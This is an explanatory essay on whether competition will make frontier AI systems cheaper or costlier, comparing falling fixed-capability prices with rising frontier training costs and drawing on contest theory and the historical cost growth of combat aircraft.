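# Will competition make frontier AI systems cheaper or costlier over time?

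## What does it mean for an AI system to get cheaper or costlier?

Companies and governments compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In most markets competition lowers prices, as it has for computers and televisions. But through decades of rivalry between states, each generation of combat aircraft tended to cost more than the one it replaced. AI currently seems to be getting both cheaper and costlier. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of getting a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Meanwhile, the cost of training the leading systems is rising 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

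The two figures measure different things, so they do not conflict. Last year's performance can become very cheap while developers spend more than ever to stay at the frontier. It is easy to quote the wrong figure, though, and the two suggest very different futures.

### What the money buys

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a later stage in which developers refine the model for particular uses. It puts the cost of data, staff and computing power for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

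Inference is the computation done each time someone uses the finished model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) contrasts it with training, which a developer pays for once and can spread over every customer, whereas inference has to be paid for at every use. A model can therefore be very expensive to build but cheap to run. Running a model can also be expensive. Many recent models work through long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more computation at every use.

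Models take in and produce text in tokens, small chunks that average about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. Sellers usually quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input (what the user sends) and output (what the model generates). Reasoning models also generate tokens that the user never sees, which OpenAI bills as output.

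Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these "open-weight" models. A person who does so pays only for inference, not for training. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

### Frontier cost and fixed-capability price

Frontier cost is what someone must spend at a given time to have or use one of the best systems at that time. Fixed-capability price is what it costs at different dates to get the same level of performance, such as a particular score on a particular exam.

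The cost of matching a given model can fall while the cost of building the best model rises. Suppose the best model today costs 100 to build. A year later, better chips and methods let a developer build an equally capable model for 20, but the new best model costs 300. The table extends this invented example by one more year at the same rates.

| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
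| Today's best model, or its equal | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Next year's best model, or its equal | not yet possible | 300 | 60 |
| The best model in two years | not yet possible | not yet possible | 900 |

Each row shows the price of a fixed level of capability, which falls fivefold a year. The diagonal from 100 to 300 to 900 shows the cost of a frontier system, which triples every year. After one year, it would be accurate to report either that AI had become 80 percent cheaper or that its cost had tripled.

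METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, formalises the fixed-capability price as "expenditure at fixed score", the least a user must spend on running a system for it to reach a chosen score. This amount is finite only if the system can reach that score at all, and METR sees some reason to believe that new models often reach scores that an earlier model would almost never have reached at any expense. The price history of a given level of capability therefore begins when a frontier system first reaches it, and the first price is the cost of running that system.

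A short model of training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) helps explain why the rows and the diagonal behave so differently. A developer that invests *i* dollars in computation gets performance *p* = *f*(*i*), and *f* rises over time because chips give more computation per dollar and better methods need less computation. This technical progress has both an "access effect" (a given level of performance takes less money) and a "performance effect" (a given sum buys more performance).

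Technical progress is enough to explain why costs fall along the rows, but not why they rise along the diagonal. If every developer in the example held its budget at 100, next year's best model would still beat today's and the frontier cost would stay flat. It rises to 300 only because a developer chooses to spend that much, perhaps to move faster than efficiency gains alone allow or because a rival is about to. Competition influences that choice, and its effect depends heavily on whether a system is valuable for what it does or for outperforming competitors' systems.

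A government that wants its own AI faces both kinds of cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI programmes and export controls, describes the cost of competing at the frontier as large and growing, but says that "Capability at a fixed level becomes cheap quickly". The cheap system may be useful, but by definition it lags behind what an adversary might field.

### Costs, prices and finished tasks

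An AI system's cost is what its maker spends, and its price is what the buyer pays. The difference is the seller's margin, which can shrink, grow or become negative without any change in the technology. Lower AI prices may mean that computation has become cheaper, or only that sellers have begun to undercut each other.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used open-weight models to separate the effect of technology on prices from the effect of shrinking margins. Any company with the hardware can host an open-weight model, so they expect its price to include little markup over the cost of the chips, and its price trend to mostly reflect technology. Where prices across all models, including closed ones, fell faster than prices for open-weight models, they attribute the difference to shrinking margins. The method is reasonable but rough, because open and closed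 models differ in more than the competition they face.

One firm's price is another firm's cost. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and rental prices for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, had moved in opposite directions during 2026. For a company that rents GPUs and sells tokens, the rental is a cost and the token is the product. The two prices need not move together, because the token price also depends on how many tokens a chip produces per hour and on the company's margin.

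Buyers, for their part, want finished work, and tokens are only the unit on the invoice. The Decoder, a trade news site, compares the token price to the price of petrol, which does not tell a driver what the trip from Berlin to Munich will cost. METR's note includes a measure that Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025, the "cost-of-pass": the cost of one attempt at a task divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. Take an invented pair of models. One charges $1 per million tokens, uses two million tokens per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, so a success costs $8 on average. The other charges $4 per million, uses one million and succeeds four times in five, and a success costs $5. The model with the higher token price does the job for less. (The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and it leaves out the cost of checking which answers are right. In real work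 that can be the larger expense.)

The number of tokens used per task varies widely. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The models worked as agents, opening files, making changes and running tools over many steps without a person's help. This took on the order of a thousand times more tokens than an ordinary chat about code, mainly because the software feeds the whole history of the job back into the model at every step. On the same problem, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Runs that used more tokens were not reliably more successful, and customers pay for failed attempts as well.

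The price of a token can fall while the cost of the best available performance rises. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if inference becomes ten times cheaper, but the next small improvement in performance requires a hundred times as much inference, the best performance costs ten times as much.

A customer's total spending can rise even as prices fall. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped more than 90 percent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this a case of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. A company whose AI budget has doubled may be paying less for each job but running far more jobs.

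### Inflation and the time to a tenfold change

Money loses value over time, so anyone comparing prices across decades has to specify whether they are nominal or real. Nominal prices are in the money of the day. Real prices remove general inflation, so if an aircraft's price doubles while prices in general also double, its real price has not changed. Epoch AI makes this adjustment when it tracks chip performance per dollar in "constant 2025 dollars". The adjustment doesn't account for quality, and the later aircraft may be a much better machine. A fixed-capability price tries to solve this problem by holding performance constant.

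Growth rates for weapons usually come as a few percent a year and growth rates for AI as multiples, which makes them hard to compare by eye. A convenient common measure is the number of years a tenfold change takes. If a cost multiplies by a factor *g* each year, then after *T* years it has multiplied by *g* to the power *T*. Setting that equal to 10 and taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln 10 / ln *g*

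where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 10 is about 2.303. For a rise of 6 percent a year, *g* is 1.06, ln *g* is 0.0583, and *T* comes to about 40 years. For a 3.5-fold yearly rise, ln *g* is 1.253 and *T* is 1.8 years.

| Yearly rise | Years to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | 78 |
| 6 percent | 40 |
| 10 percent | 24 |
| doubling | 3.3 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 |
| fivefold | 1.4 |

Small differences in the growth rate matter much more when costs rise slowly. Suppose the 6 percent were a nominal rate and general inflation ran at 3 percent. The real factor would be 1.06 divided by 1.03, or 1.029, and the tenfold rise would take 80 years instead of 40. The same correction moves the 3.5-fold case only from 1.84 years to 1.88. Confusing real and nominal figures can therefore make an estimate for warships wrong by a factor of two, but it barely changes one for AI.

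The formula also works for falling prices if *g* is the earlier price divided by the later one. A fall of 30 percent a year leaves 70 percent of the price, so *g* is 1/0.7, or 1.43, and a tenfold fall takes six and a half years. Using 1.3 instead would wrongly give nearly nine. Roodman's 13-fold fall per year and 47 percent fall per quarter are the same rate, because a price that keeps 53 percent of its value each quarter drops to about a thirteenth after four quarters. Epoch AI's dashboard also gives growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Fivefold yearly growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold increase takes 1/0.7 years, which is the 1.4 years in the table.

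All of this assumes that the growth rate holds. A cost that starts at $100 million and grows 3.5-fold every year would reach about $28 trillion in a decade, close to the yearly output of the United States, so growth would have to slow well before then.

### Why forecasters of proliferation need both numbers

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous AI capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors, and to reach others as the cost of matching those models falls. Frontier cost affects who can develop a dangerous capability first, while the price of a fixed capability affects how long others must wait for it. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, anyone able to run the model gets the capability immediately, regardless of what it would have cost to train an equivalent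 model.

Cottier (2025) concludes in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the newest models need thorough testing while they are still expensive to use, even though such testing is expensive, because the same abilities will soon be cheap and widely available. A forecaster who watched only the rising cost of the frontier would miss this fall in price. In the invented table, a group with 25 to spend cannot afford the best model in any year, but within one year it can afford a model as good as today's best.

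## Why can competition push costs either way?

Competition can lower prices and raise spending in the same industry. Sellers push prices down when they undercut one another. But when each buyer needs something better than its rivals have, competition among buyers can push spending up even while the technology gets cheaper.

### Sellers who compete on price

When several firms sell the same product and one charges well above the cost of supplying it, another can take its customers by charging slightly less. This undercutting stops only when the price has fallen to the cost of supply, including a normal return for investors. *Defence investment cost escalation* (Hove and Lillekvelland, 2015), a report from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, uses this textbook case as its baseline. When there are few firms, or each sells a unique product, a seller can keep the price up by supplying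 less.

Undercutting can only shrink margins so far, so prices can keep falling for decades only if the cost of supply falls too. Competition helps lower that cost, because a firm that finds a cheaper method wins customers until its rivals copy it. Electronics is the best-known case. *Intergenerational Equipment Cost Escalation* (Davies, Eager and colleagues, 2012), a research paper for the UK Ministry of Defence, cites Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of cheap components on a chip had been doubling every year, and that each transistor cost less as more of them fitted on a chip. Weapons also contain more and more electronics, yet their prices did not fall in the same way. *Defence Equipment Cost Inflation in Europe* (Davies, Bangert and Watson, 2015), a later study for the European Defence Agency, credits competition between producers, along with the limits of what consumers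 can afford, for restraining the prices of civilian goods.

A camera takes the same pictures whatever camera the neighbours own. Its owner has no reason to spend more because they did.

### Buyers who compete for rank

A tournament good is a good whose value depends on being better than a rival's, not on its performance as such. Hove and Lillekvelland give the example of a football player, whom a club values only by comparison with the players on other teams. Penney (2016), in *An Overview of the Defence and Peace Economics Special Issue*, applies the idea to states, arguing that they try to maximise the difference between their own capability and an adversary's.

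Two British defence analysts, Philip Pugh and David Kirkpatrick, developed this argument about weapons from the 1980s on. Pugh wrote that the benefits of better arms are "largely those of devaluing existing equipment, especially that of the adversary". In his example of battleships, the power of naval guns to penetrate armour rose fourfold over the period he studied, and so did the power of armour to resist them. Navies paid for both improvements, but the balance between guns and armour stayed about the same.

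Kirkpatrick (2003), in *A UK Perspective On Defence Equipment Acquisition*, thinks weapons prices should be compared with those of other things people buy in order to win, such as equipment for professional athletes, American presidential campaigns and star fund managers. He calls the comparison with consumer electronics, which critics of defence ministries often make, "spurious and misleading". Football transfer fees show how steeply prices rise near the top. By Hove and Lillekvelland's rough figures, a striker in the second tier of English football might cost £1 million, an average Premier League striker £7 million, and one at a top-three club £35 million, though nobody expects the most expensive to score 35 times as many goals as the cheapest.

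A weapon's value does not depend entirely on how it compares with other weapons. Kirkpatrick himself notes that cheaper, less effective designs are good enough for training, for low-intensity conflict, and for regions where no rival has first-rate equipment. Whether something is a tournament good depends partly on who else is buying.

### Kirkpatrick's cycle and the loops around it

Kirkpatrick (2004), in *Trends in the costs of weapon systems and the consequences*, starts from the claim that the relative performance of rival forces' equipment largely determines the outcome of military operations. Hove and Lillekvelland reproduce the cycle that he draws from it, which has four steps:

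1. A new technology arrives, and a country buys a weapon that is more effective and more expensive.
2. The rival gets the same technology. The weapon still costs as much, but the advantage has gone.
3. The country goes on buying the weapon, and the factory gets better at making it, so the unit cost falls somewhat.
4. Another new technology arrives, and the cycle repeats from a higher starting cost.

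Costs can fall a lot during production. Hartley (2022), in *Augustine, costs and defense industries*, gives the traditional rule for aircraft factories, that each doubling of total output cuts the labour per aircraft by 20 percent. If the first aircraft takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800 and the fourth 640. The unit production cost of the Meteor, a British fighter, fell by about three-quarters in real terms over one contract, though that of the Hunter, another British fighter, fell by only 17 percent. So the cycle raises costs over the long run only if each new generation adds more cost than production experience removes. Suppose a fighter costs 100, its successor costs 180, and experience brings the successor down to 140. The next generation then starts from 140. If experience had brought the successor down to 90, the same cycle would have made fighters cheaper.

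Neither side gains an advantage, but a country that stops buying while its rival continues falls behind. Countries also don't know exactly what their adversaries have, so they have reason to aim for more than parity. Kirkpatrick (2003) thinks only a worldwide treaty freezing military technology could stop the rise in costs. He considers such a treaty virtually impossible to negotiate and even harder to enforce, since states can develop many of the technologies in secret. The defence scholar Malcolm Chalmers objects that rising costs burden the adversary as well, so their effect on relative strength is ambiguous. His point about who bears the burden is fair, but it doesn't show that the escalation will stop.

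Kirkpatrick and Pugh had already described in 1983 how the rivalry feeds two further loops inside each country.

One way higher costs can lead to further increases is through production. When aircraft cost more, a country buys fewer, so the factory gains less experience, has less reason to invest in better tooling, and spreads development costs over fewer aircraft. Suppose development costs $6 billion and each aircraft then costs $40 million to build. The total is $60 million per aircraft if the country buys 300, and $80 million for the same aircraft if it buys 150.

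A second cycle raises development costs. When projects become more expensive, a country starts them less often. Each project then has to make a bigger jump in technology, which takes longer and provokes more studies and debate, raising its cost further.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Drivers of Defence Cost Inflation* (2022) reports that falling orders have reduced the number of British suppliers, including shipyards, in many parts of the defence market, and that the remaining firms have less incentive to keep costs down. Competition between buyers can therefore weaken the price competition between sellers that would otherwise have held costs down.

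The arms race requires a rival, but the production and development loops would amplify a cost increase from any source, including bad management. Rising costs alone therefore don't prove that rivalry caused them. The production loop would also work differently for AI, because a developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost.

### What a buyer does with better technology

At any given time, prices usually rise more and more steeply towards the top of the quality range, even for goods that nobody competes over. In 2014, Canon's professional lenses with focal lengths up to 200 millimetres cost at most $2,200, while its 800-millimetre lens cost $13,500. Canon made its 1,200-millimetre lens practically by hand, at about two a year, after growing the crystals for months. Complexity and tiny production runs are enough to explain why the best goods cost a lot, but rivalry is needed to explain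 why the price of the best keeps rising.

Hove and Lillekvelland use television sets to show that the effect of better technology on spending depends on what the buyer chooses. The buyer can get the same quality as before for less money, better quality for the same money, or much better quality for more money. They describe choosing the second option when they replaced a 28-inch cathode-ray television with a 40-inch flat screen at no extra cost.

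They then imagine that only the largest half of the televisions in any block of flats would work at any time. A household that bought the same size for less money would soon have a set that didn't work, and so would one that bought a slightly larger set while its neighbours bought much larger ones. This would push everyone towards the third option of buying a much larger set. Half the sets would still not work, and the whole block would be paying more.

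Buyers who seek rank choose the third option for the same reason, but the other two remain available. The 28-inch set of the old quality is now cheap, whether or not anyone in the block wants it.

### How much is it worth spending to win?

Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen worked out a condition for this while studying wages. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1979), they asked why a company president might earn three times as much as a vice-president, when a promotion can hardly triple a person's skills overnight. They answered that the president's salary works like the prize in a tennis match, giving everyone below a reason to invest in winning it.

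In their model each of two contestants chooses an investment *μ*, which costs *C*(*μ*). Performance is the investment plus luck, and the better performer wins. The winner gets *W*₁ and the loser *W*₂. If *P* is the probability of winning, a contestant expects to end up with

*P* × *W*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *W*₂ − *C*(*μ*)

and does best by investing up to the point where

marginal cost of investing = (increase in *P* from investing a little more) × (*W*₁ − *W*₂).

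Suppose winning a war rather than losing it is worth $2 billion to a country, and spending another $10 million on fighters would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. That increase is worth $20 million, so the country should keep spending until another $10 million adds only half a point, which is worth $10 million. If spending the same $10 million on better trucks adds a tenth of a point, it is worth only $2 million, and the country should keep its old trucks. Hove and Lillekvelland apply the condition this way. The best fighter gives control of the air, so having better fighters than the enemy is essential, while having better trucks gains an army little.

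Adding the same sum to both the winner's payoff, *W*₁, and the loser's, *W*₂, doesn't change how much contestants spend, because only the gap between the two matters. Lowering the loser's payoff therefore raises spending just as much as raising the winner's by the same amount. When chance decides more of the outcome, contestants spend less for the same gap, because a given investment adds less to their probability of winning.

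Lazear and Rosen's conclusion that such tournaments can be efficient doesn't carry over to war, where no one sets the gap between winning and losing at a sensible level. In their model, firms choose the prizes, and a firm that sets too wide a gap between them provokes wasteful effort and loses its workers to a competitor.

### A worked contest

A model that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 gives a definite answer about what happens when the means of competing get cheaper. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out the general solution. Here are two equal rivals competing for a prize worth *V*. One buys *x* units of effort and the other buys *y*, at a price *c* per unit. The first rival's chance of winning is

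*x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ).

The exponent *r* measures how strongly effort affects the odds of winning. If one rival puts in twice as much effort as the other, its odds are two to one when *r* = 1 and four to one when *r* = 2. When *r* = 0, effort makes no difference.

Each rival buys effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. When the two are buying equal amounts, one more unit raises the buyer's chance of winning by *r*/(4*x*), which is worth *rV*/(4*x*). Setting this equal to the price *c* and multiplying both sides by *x* gives

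*cx* = *rV*/4.

The left side is what each rival spends. The price of effort does not appear on the right.

If two rivals compete for a $100 million prize by buying computation, and *r* = 1, each spends $25 million. Suppose computation then becomes ten times cheaper for both.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit of computation | $1,000 | $100 |
| Units each rival buys | 25,000 | 250,000 |
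| What each rival spends | $25 million | $25 million |
| Each rival's chance of winning | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Price of the original 25,000 units | $25 million | $2.5 million |

All of the saving goes into buying more computation, so the cost of competing at the frontier stays the same, while the cost of the earlier level of effort drops by 90 percent.

Both rivals would gain by agreeing to spend less. If each spent $5 million, their chances would still be even, and each could expect a profit of $45 million instead of $25 million. But a rival that broke the agreement and spent $17 million would win 77 percent of the time and could expect a profit of about $60 million, so the agreement would need enforcement.

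In this model, each rival's spending rises only if the prize or the decisiveness of effort rises. Doubling *V* to $200 million raises each rival's spending to $50 million, while raising *r* from 1 to 1.5 instead raises it to $37.5 million. The formula holds up to *r* = 2, where the two rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. Beyond that, they still spend that much on average, as *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) confirms. More rivals also raise the total. With four rivals, *r* = 1 and the original $100 million prize, each spends less, $18.75 million, but together they spend $75 million.

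*Search Contests* (2026) reaches a similar result for a quite different contest, in which players pay for one random draw after another, stop when they have a good enough one, and compare their best. Two players competing for $100 million would make an average of 50 draws each at $1 million a draw, or 500 each at $100,000 a draw. In both cases they spend an average of $100 million between them, and neither can expect a profit.

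The constant spending in Tullock's contest depends on several assumptions, and a real contest may break any of them.

If computation becomes ten times cheaper for only one of two equal rivals, Corchón's formulas for unequal contestants imply that both cut their spending, to about $8.3 million each, and that the one with cheaper computation wins ten times out of eleven. The weaker rival gets too little for its money to keep up, and the stronger one no longer has to spend as much to stay ahead.

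Neither rival has a budget limit. If neither could raise more than $10 million, both would spend all of it, and they would spend more as soon as they could borrow more, even if the prize stayed the same.

Extra effort never stops helping. Only the ratio between the two rivals' efforts counts, so a rival with twice as much has the same odds at any scale. If some amount of computation were enough for every purpose, both rivals would buy that amount and keep the savings when computation got cheaper. Spending would then fall with the price, as it does for ordinary goods.

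Spending also depends on how effort affects the chance of winning. In a model from *Success functions in large contests* (2024), luck has a fixed spread and doubling effort quadruples its cost. Each contestant's spending is proportional to *V*²/*A*, where *V* is the value of the prize and *A* sets how costly effort is. If *A* falls to a tenth, spending rises tenfold. Cheaper technology can therefore raise frontier spending, lower it or leave it flat, depending on how extra effort turns into an advantage.

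Tullock's contest is also about total spending, while Kirkpatrick's cycle is about the cost of one aircraft. If a country spends a fixed budget on fewer, better aircraft, the unit cost rises but total spending does not. Something like this happened in Britain, where Davies, Bangert and Watson found that the defence budget had stayed remarkably constant in real terms for sixty years. An AI developer usually builds one leading model at a time, so the cost of a frontier system is much closer to the total spent on competing.

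### Four predictions

If competition for rank drives the cost of weapons, four things should show up in the data.

1. Frontier cost rises in real terms from one generation to the next. This is what the cycle predicts when new technology adds more cost than production experience removes. Tullock's contest is less definite, since it allows a flat cost when the stakes are constant.
2. Frontier cost rises most where rank matters most. Fighters should show much faster growth than trucks or rifles, even though the same ministries buy all of them. If costs rose equally fast everywhere, general waste or rising wages would be a better explanation.
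3. The rise slows when rivalry eases, because the gap between winning and losing narrows. The effect may take a decade or more to appear, since a weapon that enters service in peacetime may have begun as a wartime or Cold War project.
4. The fixed-capability price need not rise. Rivals who pour every technical gain into better performance still leave the old performance cheaper to buy. If the price of constant quality turned out to be rising quickly too, rank-seeking could not be the whole explanation, and the causes would have to include something like dearer materials or weak competition between suppliers.

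## How fast did weapons costs rise?

In 1979 Norman Augustine, who worked in both the Pentagon and the aerospace industry, published a study showing that the unit cost of American combat aircraft had grown exponentially since 1910. He extended the trend until it met his projection of the defence budget and concluded, "In the year 2054, the entire defense budget will purchase just one aircraft." He presented this forecast as a joke, but he based it on serious data, and defence officials came to call the trend Augustine's law.

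Accounts of his rate differ. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes a tenfold rise every 20 years in CSIS's *Updating Augustine’s Law*. Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine’s Law*, reads Augustine's charts as a fourfold rise every ten years. The growth factor for a single year is the twentieth root of 10 in the first case and the tenth root of 4 in the second:

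10^(1/20) = 1.122 and 4^(1/10) = 1.149.

These rates are 12 and 15 percent a year. The difference compounds, so after 40 years costs have risen a hundredfold at the first rate and 256-fold at the second.

Both rates include inflation. Johnstone points out that American consumer prices rose 26-fold between 1913 and 2019, or about 3.1 percent a year. A rough adjustment for that inflation leaves Augustine's trend with real growth of about 9 percent a year on the first reading and 11 percent on the second. The year 2054 also depends on the projected defence budget. Augustine's charts imply that the budget grows by only 2.5 percent a year, but by 2019 the actual budget was nearly twice what they implied.

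CSIS updated the data in 2024. The F-35 cost an average of $140 million when it entered service in 2016, excluding development and maintenance. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, estimated that the next crewed fighter would cost $300 million. These prices rise far more slowly than Augustine predicted, although CSIS presents them as a continuation of his law. If the new fighter entered service in 2030, the increase would be 5.6 percent a year. A tenfold rise every 20 years would have put its price at $700 million. Adjusting for inflation slows the rise without reversing it, though CSIS describes the trend as much the same either way.

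### Growth in real terms

David Kirkpatrick and Philip Pugh, the British analysts who described the arms-race cycle, estimated in 1983 that the real unit cost of combat aircraft had risen by 8.3 percent a year since the Second World War. According to *Puolustusmateriaalin hintakehitys*, a Finnish study of defence prices by Lehtonen and Anteroinen, Kirkpatrick and Pugh compared the average production cost of the first hundred aircraft of each type. Using the first hundred keeps a long production run from making one type look cheap. Other researchers cannot check the estimate because the underlying data are unavailable. Kirkpatrick later raised it to 11.5 percent for fighters. In 2007, Pugh used costs per kilogram from many countries and estimated only 4 percent for fighter and strike aircraft.

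Davies and colleagues set out to replace these private datasets with one that they could document. They gathered British equipment costs from 1955 to 2011 out of parliamentary answers, official estimates, the ministry's asset register and the Jane's reference books, and converted everything to 2009 prices. For each class of equipment they then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost:

ln *U* = *α* + *β* × *T*

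Here *U* is the average unit cost of a type, *T* is the date, halfway through its generation, at which it was in service, and the slope *β* is the yearly growth rate. For combat aircraft, *β* was 0.058, so cost rose by about 5.8 percent a year, which implies a tenfold rise in about 40 years. The cost of frigates rose by 4.3 percent a year and that of destroyers by 2.6 percent.

Their figures for five British combat aircraft show what such a rate means in money. The last column gives the compound growth rate since the aircraft in the row above.

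| Aircraft | Entered service | Unit cost, 2009 prices | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 1955 | £4.29 million | |
| Lightning | 1960 | £4.55 million | 1.2 percent |
| Harrier | 1968 | £8.66 million | 8.4 percent |
| Tornado | 1979 | £29.59 million | 11.8 percent |
| Typhoon | 2006 | £66.64 million | 3.1 percent |

The Typhoon cost about 15.5 times as much as the Hunter (66.64/4.29), which works out to growth of 5.5 percent a year over 51 years. At Kirkpatrick and Pugh's 8.3 percent, a Typhoon would have cost about £250 million. The paper's text puts the Typhoon at nearly 3,000 percent above the Hunter, but its own figures give about 1,450 percent. It also gives steeper rates for each step, such as 22 percent a year from the Harrier to the Tornado, because it divides the total rise by the number of years without compounding.

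Davies and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use prices. If a country spends the same real sum on combat aircraft every year while the unit cost rises, its fleet has to shrink. They inferred from the number of British combat aircraft in service between 1964 and 2009 that unit costs rose 4.7 percent a year. The method attributes any shrinkage to rising costs, even if the air force needed fewer aircraft, but its estimate is close to the one based on prices.

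The cost of American fighters rose at a similar rate. Johnstone collected costs for 23 types that entered service between 1949 and 2016, adjusted them to 2018 dollars and estimated the cost of the hundredth aircraft of each type, so that types at different stages of production were comparable. That cost rose by 6.6 percent a year. Fighters also became heavier, so the cost per pound rose more slowly, by 4.4 percent a year.

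### Did the same quality get dearer?

A Typhoon costs more than a Hunter partly because it is a better aircraft. Growth in unit cost therefore tracks the cost of frontier aircraft. Measuring the price of a fixed capability requires a separate estimate that holds quality constant.

Davies and colleagues added the equipment's physical characteristics to their regression, including weight, length, speed and range. Longer ships also tend to be heavier and wider, so an ordinary regression cannot separate the effects of these features on cost. They picked the features that mattered most using principal component analysis, which combines correlated measurements into a few uncorrelated variables. The chosen features were width, range and depth in the water for destroyers, weight and range for frigates, and weight for combat aircraft. The slope on the date then measures the cost growth that these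 features do not explain.

| | Growth per year | Growth per year after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyers | 2.6 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Frigates | 4.3 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Combat aircraft | 5.8 percent | 5.7 percent |

They conclude that changes in the specified characteristics explain most, if not all, of the cost growth, including for combat aircraft. Their estimates support this for destroyers, where controlling for those characteristics removes about 60 percent of the growth. The controls remove about half of the growth for frigates and almost none for combat aircraft.

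Weight is a poor measure of an aircraft's quality, which may explain the result. In their data, the Typhoon weighs slightly less than the Tornado but costs more than twice as much. The remaining 5.7 percent a year therefore includes both true price growth and the cost of better electronics, materials and engines, which the regression did not control for. Their finding for tanks is doubtful because controlling for engine size may also have removed true price growth. Engine size accounted for the whole trend, but with only five types of tank, a regression can hardly separate the effect of larger engines from that of later dates.

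Measures of fighting ability fit costs better. Augustine had claimed that unit cost tracked time more closely than it tracked speed, weight or manoeuvrability. Johnstone tested this against scores from a 1980 study that rated American aircraft on payload, range, speed and survivability, among other qualities, with the F-4B fighter set at 10. The average score rose from 3.9 for the first generation of jets to 20.2 for the fourth, and the scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation in cost. By his estimates, the cost of a 30,000-pound fighter rose about fourfold over the same generations, while the score rose fivefold. The comparison is loose because fighters were also getting heavier, so the later scores partly reflect size. Still, it weakens Augustine's claim that buyers were paying for little more than the passing of time.

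A hedonic price index tries to separate quality from price directly. Harmon, Levine and Horowitz (2014), in *Inflation Adjustments for Defense Acquisition*, built one for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the US Defense Department. They used the nominal prices of 11 designs of tactical aircraft, from the F-14 to the F-35, and 11 later versions of them, beginning in 1973. In simplified form, their regression is

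ln(price) = year effect + 0.83 × ln(weight) + 0.30 × ln(speed) + other features + production quantity.

The other features are the share of advanced materials in the structure, whether the aircraft is fifth-generation (with stealth and combined sensor data) and whether it can land vertically. The year effect has a separate value for each year, which measures how much more an aircraft cost that year than one with the same features in another year. These values make up the index.

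Suppose that a fighter cost $30 million and that one 20 percent heavier cost $60 million ten years later. The weight coefficient implies that the extra weight should have raised the price by 16 percent, to $34.9 million. The rest of the increase, from $34.9 million to $60 million, is a 72 percent rise in the price of constant quality, or 5.6 percent a year.

Harmon and colleagues calculated two versions of the index. The full version holds production quantities constant. Their preferred version omits quantities, so it includes any increase in aircraft prices caused by shorter production runs.

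| | 1973–2013 | 1985–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-quality price, full version | 6.5 percent a year | 3.8 percent a year |
| Constant-quality price, preferred version | 5.9 percent a year | 4.8 percent a year |
| General inflation | 3.7 percent a year | 2.4 percent a year |

The price of aircraft of the same quality rose by between 1.4 and 2.7 percent a year after inflation. Johnstone puts growth in the unit cost of American fighters at 6.6 percent a year. Together, these figures suggest that well under half of the real increase came from higher prices for the same quality, and that the rest paid for better aircraft. The split is rough because the figures cover different periods.

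An official American index shows the opposite. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, estimates that the constant-quality price of military aircraft fell by 0.3 percent a year between 1985 and 2012, or about 2.6 percent a year in real terms. The disagreement is over how to value a new generation of aircraft. When a radically new aircraft appears, the bureau treats its whole price difference over the old one, less the savings it expects from production experience, as an improvement in quality, so little is left to count as inflation. Harmon and colleagues suspected that this explained the gap but did not have the bureau's data to confirm it. Their own index could overstate price growth. It puts the premium for a fifth-generation aircraft at only 11 percent, and if stealth and combined sensors are worth much more than that, some of what the index counts as price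 growth is improvement in quality.

Horowitz and Harmon (2016), in *The Role of Inflation and Price Escalation Adjustments*, tested IDA's approach by fitting the model using only prices available when the F-35 entered full development in 2001. The model's estimates came close to what the F-35 actually cost. A version that used general inflation in place of the hedonic index fitted past prices worse and gave substantially lower estimates for the F-35. It also put the fifth-generation premium at 44 percent, against 24 percent in the hedonic version. Fifth-generation aircraft are the newest in the data, so a model that allows too little for rising prices attributes the excess to their new features. IDA warns that programme managers will run short of money if they budget for general inflation and fighter prices rise faster.

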